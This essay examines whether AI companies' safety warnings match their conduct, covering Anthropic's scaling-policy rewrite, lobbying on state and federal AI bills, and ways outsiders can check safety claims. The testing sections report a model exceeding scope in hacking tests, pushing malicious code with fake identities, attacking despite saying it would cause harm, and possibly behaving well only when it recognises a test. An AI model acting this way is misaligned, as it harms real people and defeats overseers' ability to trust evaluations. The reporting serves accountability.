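Anthropic's policy rewrite in February 2026 mattered most, because the company had previously promised to keep the risk from its own models acceptably low whatever its rivals did. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) still requires a delay in two situations, both involving models that could replace the company's research staff or double the pace of AI progress. If Anthropic has a clear lead, it must wait until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained or it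 loses the lead. If all its close competitors have strong safeguards, Anthropic must match them.

Anthropic's policy does not require a delay when careless competitors are close behind, the kind of race the company warns about. In other cases, the policy says only that the company "would strongly consider pausing".

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change: tests were too ambiguous to show when a model had crossed a threshold, the political climate had turned against regulation, and one company could not meet the strictest requirements alone. As an example of the last problem, it cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security good enough to stop the most capable governments is "currently not possible". Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that it made little sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead"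 (quoted in PC Gamer).

Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI companies closely, objected that Anthropic had abandoned many previous commitments, including one not to go ahead when doing so would be dangerous (Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*). Anthropic had said in earlier versions of the policy that it might lower its safeguards if competitors did not adopt similar ones, but many readers had taken the policy as a firm promise to stop. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, argued that honesty about constraints was better than promises a company would not keep, but warned that other companies might use the change as an excuse to weaken their own rules.

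Both reactions are reasonable, but the change makes the original policy weaker evidence of what Anthropic believes. The company says it rewrote the rules before its models reached the higher levels, so it never had to keep the most demanding part of the promise. Meanwhile, its reputation had helped it recruit. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive writes that many of the people he recruited joined because the company was known for responsible practices.

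Anthropic also decides for itself whether a model has crossed a threshold. The threshold for automated research is meant to detect the self-acceleration that Amodei gave as a reason for slowing down in September 2026. But progress has to double in speed to cross it, and outsiders cannot easily measure that.

### Would stopping alone change anything?

All three companies' clauses about rivals rely on the argument that a company that stops alone will fall behind without making the world much safer. Economists call this a collective-action problem. Suppose four companies are racing to build more powerful AI. Racing earns a company 10 points, but every company that races creates a danger that takes 4 points from each of the four.

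- If all four race, each earns 10 and loses 16, so each ends up at −6.
- If one stops, it earns nothing and still loses 12 because of the others, so it ends up at −12.
- If all four stop, each ends up at 0.

Each of the four companies gets a payoff 6 higher from racing than from stopping, whatever the others do, yet all four would be better off if everyone stopped. A company in this position can sincerely want a slowdown and still refuse to slow down first.

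In this example, though, a company that stops alone does reduce the danger. Its pause would change little only if competitors hired its researchers, won its customers and sped up. Anthropic goes further and argues that such a pause could make the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace.

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement calling for the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary. Fortune (2026) named Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao among the signatories. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Signing committed the companies to little, since the statement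 was a request for government action and did not require anyone to slow down yet.

Anthropic had already said in June that it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same, in a passage quoted in BizPac Review's *Anthropic calls for slowdown in global AI development* (2026). This conditional pledge requires no action from Anthropic until there is a way to verify a slowdown and competitors agree to one. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reported that Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, doubted that Anthropic's call for a slowdown was genuine and thought Amodei wanted to continue at full speed.

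In September Amodei called for a slowdown, and in November Anthropic released a stronger version of Mythos. The release was consistent with his essay, which said that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He meant that companies should take enough time to make each model safe and let outside evaluators confirm it. But nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether it delayed the November model to do so. Outsiders also cannot verify Zuckerberg's claim to have delayed Muse, or whether OpenAI is keeping Altman's promise to the UN to slow down. A published limit on how fast a company increases its computing power would be easier to check.

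Amodei has since called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He says the danger depends on who builds AI and how carefully, and his conduct is consistent with that belief. Someone who thought the risk of catastrophe was 25% without his company and 20% with it would have a reason to continue. But every company can claim to be the careful one, and outsiders cannot measure such a difference in risk.

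The collective-action defence is weakest for the leading company. Dave Karpf points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow, and was preparing to sell shares when it proposed the slowdown (Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*). Competitors copy the leader and spend more to catch up, so a pause by the leader could slow them too. Amodei accepts that Anthropic's lead speeds up the whole field, but he thinks it also gives the company more power to raise safety standards.

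The defence also fails for precautions that barely affect a company's competitive position. For example, competition did not force OpenAI or Anthropic to run hacking tests in a way that let their models reach other organisations' computers. Competition also gives a company no reason to oppose laws that would bind its competitors as well. If a company says it cannot stop alone, its lobbying is a good test of whether it wants everyone to slow down.

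### What the companies wanted from the law

In May 2023 Altman told a US Senate committee that the government should create an agency to license the most capable AI systems and revoke licences when necessary. The next month, *Time* reported that OpenAI had privately urged European officials in 2022 not to treat general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 as high-risk, a category with stricter duties. Two years after proposing the agency, Altman agreed with a senator that a heavy-handed system of prior approval like Europe's would be "disastrous" for the United States in the AI race. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that in June 2026 OpenAI again argued that governments, not "private companies acting alone", should decide the rules.

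Altman may have changed his mind about licensing for good reasons, such as Chinese competition. But his 2023 proposal would have burdened OpenAI only if Congress had adopted it. Companies' positions on specific bills with a real chance of passing are better evidence of whether they believe their warnings.

California's SB 1047 would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans and submit to audits, and would have let the state sue over catastrophic harm. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Anthropic asked for changes, including one to stop the state from enforcing the bill before any harm had happened. After legislators made many of these changes, Anthropic wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Elon Musk supported the bill, although his company would have had to comply. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

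A year later Newsom signed SB 53, a milder law that requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Anthropic had endorsed it three weeks earlier. OpenAI had asked Newsom to let companies comply by following European or federal rules instead. Amodei says Anthropic argued for a stronger law and took a political risk by supporting regulation when it was unpopular. The law required little change from Anthropic, which already published a framework. It also does little to protect Anthropic from small competitors, because many of its duties apply only to companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue. According to Lawfare, though, start-ups dispute that such limits spare them the burden.

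In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei complained that politics moves far too slowly for AI. According to The Decoder, he proposed that models should have to pass technical inspections before release, as aircraft do, and that a government agency should be able to block or withdraw dangerous ones. On 16 October Politico published a confidential draft of a federal bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress.

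| | Amodei's public proposal | Anthropic's draft bill |
|---|---|---|
| Who could block a model | A government agency | A federal court, at the request of the Commerce Department |
| Grounds for blocking it | Unacceptable risk | A foreseeable and imminent risk of over $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people |
| Who would test it | Qualified third parties | Evaluators who register with the government but need no licence |

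According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, the draft also limited the possible causes of the harm to biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that escape their developer's control. It would have overridden some state AI safety laws, including SB 53, but not child safety laws. In 2025 Amodei had opposed a proposal to bar states from regulating AI for ten years, according to CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency*.

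The biggest difference from the public proposal is the burden of proof. Under the draft, the government would have had to show that a model was dangerous, whereas an aircraft maker must show that a plane is safe before it carries passengers. The court would not have had to defer to the government's experts. Amodei warned in September of a disaster within six to twelve months, and a judge might well decide that a danger that far off was not imminent.

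*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) compares Anthropic's draft bill with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in July. Hashim found Anthropic's draft better on company security and on models that escape control, but weaker on blocking models and on standards for evaluators. The draft would have let evaluators certify themselves and accept payment from developers. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expected evaluators to compete by offering the least bothersome audits at the lowest price. The Commerce Department could not have tightened the standards later without a new act of Congress.

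Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the company had shared its draft bill with only a few congressional offices and that the draft did not include everything Anthropic wanted. He said the ideas in Amodei's essay on pacing were so new that the company was still working out whether they could become law (Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). He also called the wording on state laws "not precise enough" and promised to revise it.

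Anthropic had a legitimate reason to want a court involved, because the government's export controls had led it to shut down a model in June. But a right to a quick appeal would also have given it some protection, without leaving a dangerous model on sale while a judge considered the case.

Anthropic's draft looks more like the work of a company protecting itself from officials than one trying to stop or burden its competitors. It does not let the government stop companies quickly, as Anthropic would want if it feared reckless competitors above all, or require the expensive licences it would have asked for if it were using fear to burden them. In a November essay, Amodei proposed tougher principles for federal law, including speed limits on AI that builds its own successors, but an essay commits Anthropic to less than the text it takes to Congress.

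### What the companies gave up

Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, said the draft bill made him "viscerally angry". He then listed other conduct that he thought contradicted Anthropic's warnings, including deals for $500 billion worth of computing power, heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research, and the rewritten safety framework. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports Amodei's reply that the computing deals and research were ordinary business that predated his call for a slowdown, and that the framework needed flexibility. Amodei agreed that Anthropic could have handled the bill better.

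Amodei countered with his own list of actions that he said had improved safety at a high commercial cost. The table shows some of these actions, along with promises by several companies.

| Action | What the company gave up | What it gained |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's limited release of Mythos | Early sales | Publicity, and time to build safeguards |
| Anthropic's filters against biological weapons | Some harmless uses, and computing power | Less risk of a disaster and the lawsuits after it |
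| Anthropic's refusal to sell to Chinese companies | Revenue | Goodwill in Washington |
| Anthropic's support for SB 53 | Some political goodwill | A reputation for backing regulation |
| Anthropic's access for outside evaluators | Some control over bad news | More trust in its claims |
| Signing the White House commitments | Almost nothing | Publicity |
| Promising to slow down if others do | Nothing so far | Publicity |

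Holding back Mythos and filtering out dangerous biology are the best evidence that AI companies believe their warnings, because a company that thought its models harmless would have had less reason to accept the cost. Outsiders don't know how large that cost was. In February Anthropic said it had introduced its stricter safeguards "at reasonable costs", but in October Amodei included the biological safeguards among actions that were "very costly to us commercially". The filters may have become stricter between the two statements.

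The refusal to sell to Chinese companies is harder to interpret. It costs money, but a company that thought AI was safe might also refuse in order to hold back foreign competitors. Mowshowitz gives Anthropic credit for accepting substantial costs, though he thinks other considerations compelled it to in several cases.

Anthropic has given up more for its stated beliefs than its critics sometimes acknowledge, but it has also loosened the promise that would have required the greatest sacrifice. OpenAI scored highest on the White House commitments, yet it opposed SB 1047 and moved away from the licensing Altman had once requested. Google also scored well and opposed SB 1047, and it made its safety framework depend partly on what other developers do.

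The gap between words and conduct is smaller at Meta, because Zuckerberg plays down catastrophe and argues against a coordinated slowdown. But Meta's chief scientist signed the statement asking the government to prepare for such a slowdown.

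## How can outsiders check what a company says about safety?

Outsiders cannot verify some safety statements, such as Zuckerberg's about the delay to Muse, but they can check others in several ways. These methods differ in what they can reveal, who controls access, and how long they take.

| Way of checking | Who controls access | How long it took in one case |
|---|---|---|
| Testing without permission | Nobody, though a company can close the testers' accounts | A year from the launch of Instagram's Teen Accounts to a published test |
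| Testing with permission | The company | One week from discovering an incident to the first report, 12 weeks to a full analysis |
| Insiders | The employee, who risks dismissal | Two years for Béjar's survey figures |
| Safety laws | Legislators and state officials | 15 days to report a serious incident in California |
| Data requests by researchers | Regulators in the European Union | Three years from the law to the first requests for internal data |
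| Court discovery | Judges | About six years for Meta's Project Mercury |

### Testing a product without permission

Anyone who can open an account can check whether a safety feature works as advertised. The audits of loot-box labels and McLean's test of Character.AI relied on this. A larger test examined Instagram's Teen Accounts, which Meta introduced in September 2024 to "reassure parents that teens are having safe experiences".

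Arturo Béjar, the former Facebook engineer, ran a first round of tests in March 2025. That June and July he worked with Cybersecurity for Democracy, a research group at New York University (NYU) and Northeastern University, on a full review. Fairplay's *Teen Accounts, Broken Promises* (2025) describes the method:

1. The researchers started from Meta's own list of 53 safety tools. They left out four that were not mainly about safety and two that did not suit the method, which left 47.
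2. They created accounts for imaginary teenagers with the default settings, for parents supervising them, and for adults and teenagers trying to reach them.
3. For each tool they wrote a realistic scenario in which it ought to work, and recorded whether it did.

Of 47 Instagram safety tools, eight (17%) worked as advertised, nine (19%) reduced harm but had notable limitations, and 30 (64%) were ineffective or no longer existed. The Irish Examiner's *Instagram's 'woefully ineffective' safety tools still put children at risk* reports, for example, that adults could easily message teenagers who did not follow them, which Teen Accounts were supposed to prevent.

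Meta called the findings "dangerously speculative" and said its tools reduce unwanted contact and exposure to harmful content, SA Observer reported. Meta's claim about its tools and the test results could both be true. A filter that a determined stranger can get round may still stop most strangers, and a test with a few accounts cannot measure how many teenagers the tools help. Only Meta has the data to measure that. Fairplay complains that Meta publicises how many tools it has released but not how well they protect anyone.

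The 64% figure also needs some care, because it counts a discontinued reminder to take a break the same as a failed message filter, which is much more dangerous. Several of the groups behind the report, including two founded by bereaved parents, were campaigning for stricter laws, though Cybersecurity for Democracy did not endorse any. Other companies' tools seem to have similar faults. NYU's *Many Child Safety Features on Social Apps Don't Work, Report Finds* describes an audit of Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube in which 51 of 86 features were broken, hard to find or missing.

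A company can still obstruct this kind of research. In August 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of NYU researchers studying political advertising, saying their data collection broke its rules. One of them, Laura Edelson, later co-wrote the report on Teen Accounts. Testing without permission also works only on products the public can use. When Anthropic held back Mythos Preview, the outsiders who checked its claims needed access from Anthropic or from someone who already had it.

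### Testing with the company's help

Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and METR, an American non-profit that studies the risk of humans losing control of AI, examine models with the developers' cooperation. They sometimes get access that customers usually lack, testing a model before its release with its protective filters switched off and reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works.

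In July 2026 UK AISI had seven models attempt break-ins on simulated networks, in 122 runs. On 28 July its security staff noticed unusual data leaving the system. They found that models had taken 19 actions against real people or organisations across ten of the runs, according to the institute's *Incident Report*. Claude Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of those actions. In the worst case, it tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and used invented identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and the institute found no evidence of real-world harm.

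The institute published this a week later and disclosed its own mistakes. It had deliberately given the models internet access, had no system designed to monitor the tests as they ran, and in some runs had worded the task so that it seemed impossible to solve within the rules. Customers use Claude under different conditions, so the incident does not show how often the model would behave this way in ordinary use.

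Anthropic first said the incident showed "the need for a broader conversation" about testing AI agents safely, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). Anthropic and the institute both published analyses on 23 October. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) acknowledged that Mythos 5 had gone beyond the intended scope in nine of its 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations.

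The institute's researchers also replayed the worst case in a simulation, where the model could do no damage. Models on long tasks work from a summary of what they have done so far. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes how the researchers added up to 16 pieces of information to this summary, suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. The more they added, the more often Mythos 5 said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person. But when they let it continue the task, it attacked in every run. When they added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 runs.

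Six of the seven models in this comparison often attacked in situations where they had answered that attacking would cause harm. A company that tested its model only by asking it what was acceptable could therefore give a false assurance in good faith.

XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer Claude models did much better. Anthropic suggested that better training may have helped, but the institute could not rule out that the newer models behaved well because they recognised a test. If so, part of the improvement might disappear in real use. Someone who read only Anthropic's analysis would have had less reason to consider that possibility.

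Outside scrutiny also helped correct Anthropic's account of its incidents. On 30 July the company had described three break-ins by its models as closer to operational failures, because Claude appeared to believe that its targets were simulated. In September Anthropic wrote that Claude's reasoning had been biased towards that conclusion despite considerable evidence against it, and that the company should not have made "such strong claims" based on what Claude said it believed. It also disclosed a fourth incident, which its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, had missed. Staff came across it while gathering records for an outside review by METR.

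### How dependence on access limits evaluators

METR's agreement with Anthropic over those four incidents runs for an initial eight weeks and can be extended only if both sides agree. Anthropic says it intends to allow as much time as METR needs, and it has let employees share confidential information. These terms are generous, but Anthropic chose them and could offer worse ones next time. An evaluator that hopes to be invited back also has a reason to soften its criticism.

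Limited testing time matters most for rare behaviour. If a model did something dangerous in one run out of 100, an evaluator who had time for only 43 runs would have a 65% chance of never seeing it. The evaluator would need about 300 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it. A short test that finds nothing dangerous is therefore weak evidence of safety, even if the testers are excellent.

In March 2026, METR also reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the work people gave it. METR agreed that the risk of such sabotage leading to a catastrophe was very low but not negligible. However, it questioned parts of Anthropic's method, including how much weight to give to tests that the model might have recognised as tests.

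Evaluators can cooperate with a company and still criticize it. UK AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release and found that, in simulations, the model carried out forbidden attacks more often than two earlier OpenAI models. The institute published the result in September under a blunt title, *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026). A government body that does not depend on AI companies for money can probably be blunter than most evaluators, but it too relies on companies to provide unreleased models.

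### Insiders

Employees can reveal what no outside test would find, such as unpublished research or a warning that managers ignored, as Béjar and Frances Haugen did at Facebook. But an employee who speaks out may lose their job, and the public then has to judge a dispute about documents it cannot see.

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, around the start of October 2026. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said on 9 October that an investigation had found "they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI also said all three had broken the rules more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator.

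The researchers gave their side in a letter to OpenAI's safety committees and in posts online:

- Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. He says the company told him verbally that it was dismissing him for the way he communicated with METR, and gave no details.
- Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems' reasoning readable by humans. He says OpenAI told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. According to the letter, he removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them and understood that senior managers supported the work.
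- Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting. She says she asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it, but the department did not. She then opened a sensitive email by accident and reported it within minutes.

These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Wang accepts that she opened the email, and the other two accept that they dealt extensively with outsiders. Korbak, Wang and Balesni write in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that OpenAI was still developing its policies for the Hugging Face investigation during the work, so honest people could disagree about whether anyone had broken them. OpenAI has a legitimate interest in protecting secrets, but it did not say publicly what each researcher had done, so outsiders cannot decide between the two accounts.

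Whichever account is right, the dismissals could discourage other OpenAI employees from speaking frankly to outside evaluators. They know that a colleague lost his job after talking to METR, and they may not know why, so their silence is now weaker evidence that nothing is wrong. The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a reason to limit METR's access. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI denied this and said it was still committed to bringing in outside evaluators. METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had called their investigation of the Hugging Face case "brief".

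Whistleblower law may offer little help to an employee who takes safety concerns to a non-profit evaluator. California's SB 53 protects certain safety staff who report a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, or a violation of SB 53 itself. They must report it to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone in the company with the power to act on it. The law does not give the same protection to employees who talk to an evaluator.

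### What the new state laws require

SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires AI developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety framework and follow it. A company that breaks its own framework can be fined, which turns a voluntary commitment into a legal duty. But the company still writes the framework and can weaken it, as long as it publishes the new version and the reasons for the change within 30 days.

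The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those that are reasonable and made in good faith. In principle, a company could break it by deliberately exaggerating a danger as well as by giving false assurances. Investors have little chance of punishing such exaggeration under securities law. The prohibition covers only catastrophic risk, so a false claim that a chatbot is suitable for 13-year-olds would normally fall under consumer law.

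Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. These incidents are defined narrowly, mainly as deaths, injuries, catastrophes, and models that deceive their developers to escape control. The hacking incidents of summer 2026 caused no known injuries, so a company might not have had to report similar ones. The reports are confidential, and the public will get only an anonymised annual summary.

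New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires large developers to publish frameworks and penalises false statements, but it gives them only 72 hours to report a serious incident. Illinois's SB 315, a similar law that Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, takes effect on the same day. From 2028 it will also require an annual independent audit of each large developer, which the other two laws do not. Auditors could check whether a company follows its framework even if there has been no accident or leak. But if developers choose and pay their auditors, the auditors may compete to be the least bothersome, as Charlie Bullock predicted evaluators would under Anthropic's draft federal bill.

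The fines are small. California and New York both allow fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, which is 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company that has to publish a framework. The laws probably work better by creating a public record that journalists, investors and later plaintiffs can compare with what the company did than through fines.

### Data for researchers in Europe

The European Union's Digital Services Act of 2022 lets researchers studying serious risks in the EU, such as harm to children's mental health, apply to a national regulator for companies' internal data. The provision covers platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The regulator decides whether to approve the application, though the company can object that a request would expose trade secrets or weaken security. Researchers who get data this way depend less on a company's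 goodwill than those who negotiate a partnership with it.

Researchers could use this system to find out how often a platform recommends harmful posts to teenagers, or what a company learned from experiments on its users. They could not request internal data until detailed rules took effect in October 2025. They have had a separate right to study public posts for longer, but enforcement was slow. The European Commission opened a case against X in December 2023 and fined it €120 million two years later, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data.

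The law does little to help people check warnings about future AI. It covers a chatbot only if the Commission classifies the service as a very large platform or search engine, and it gives researchers no general right to examine unreleased models.

### Why court discovery came years after the harm

Discovery produced the most revealing evidence about social media companies, including Project Mercury. But it cannot usually begin until someone has been hurt, and several steps then take time:

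1. The victim has to connect the injury with the product. Kaley started using YouTube at six and was 20 when the jury reached its verdict.
2. The lawsuit has to survive the company's attempts to have it dismissed. Social media companies relied on Section 230, a US law that shields websites from liability for what their users post, so plaintiffs had to argue that the design of the products had caused the harm.
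3. The two sides argue over which documents are relevant, and the company can ask the judge to keep them secret.
4. The public sees the documents when a judge unseals them or a lawyer reads them out at trial. A settlement before then may keep them private.

Federal judges combined many of the lawsuits against social media companies in October 2022, and the Mercury findings became public in November 2025. By then the study was about six years old, and many of the teenagers who were using Instagram when the study began had become adults.

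Some AI cases may move faster because families can find a chatbot's messages on a child's phone. Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI within five months of his death and could already quote what ChatGPT had told him. They would still need discovery to learn what OpenAI's own tests had shown. Lawsuits start after the harm, so they are of little use as a safeguard against the catastrophes that AI companies warn about.

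### Questions to ask about a safety statement

- Can anyone test the claim without the company's help? Researchers with ordinary accounts found that only eight of 47 Instagram safety tools worked as advertised.
- Does the evidence measure protection, or just activity? Meta publicised how many tools it had released, but not how well they protected teenagers.
- Did the testers watch what the product did, or only ask it? Mythos 5 said an attack would harm a real person and then attacked anyway.
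- How much time and access did outside evaluators have, and who decided? METR's first agreement with Anthropic lasted eight weeks, and METR called its work on the Hugging Face case brief.
- Did the evaluators accept the reasoning as well as the conclusion? METR agreed with Anthropic about the risk from Opus 4.6 but questioned some of the evidence.
- Could an employee safely contradict the statement? After the dismissals at OpenAI, its staff have reason to wonder.
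- What would the company lose if the statement were false? Under SB 53 a false statement about catastrophic risk could bring a $1 million fine, which a large developer could easily afford.
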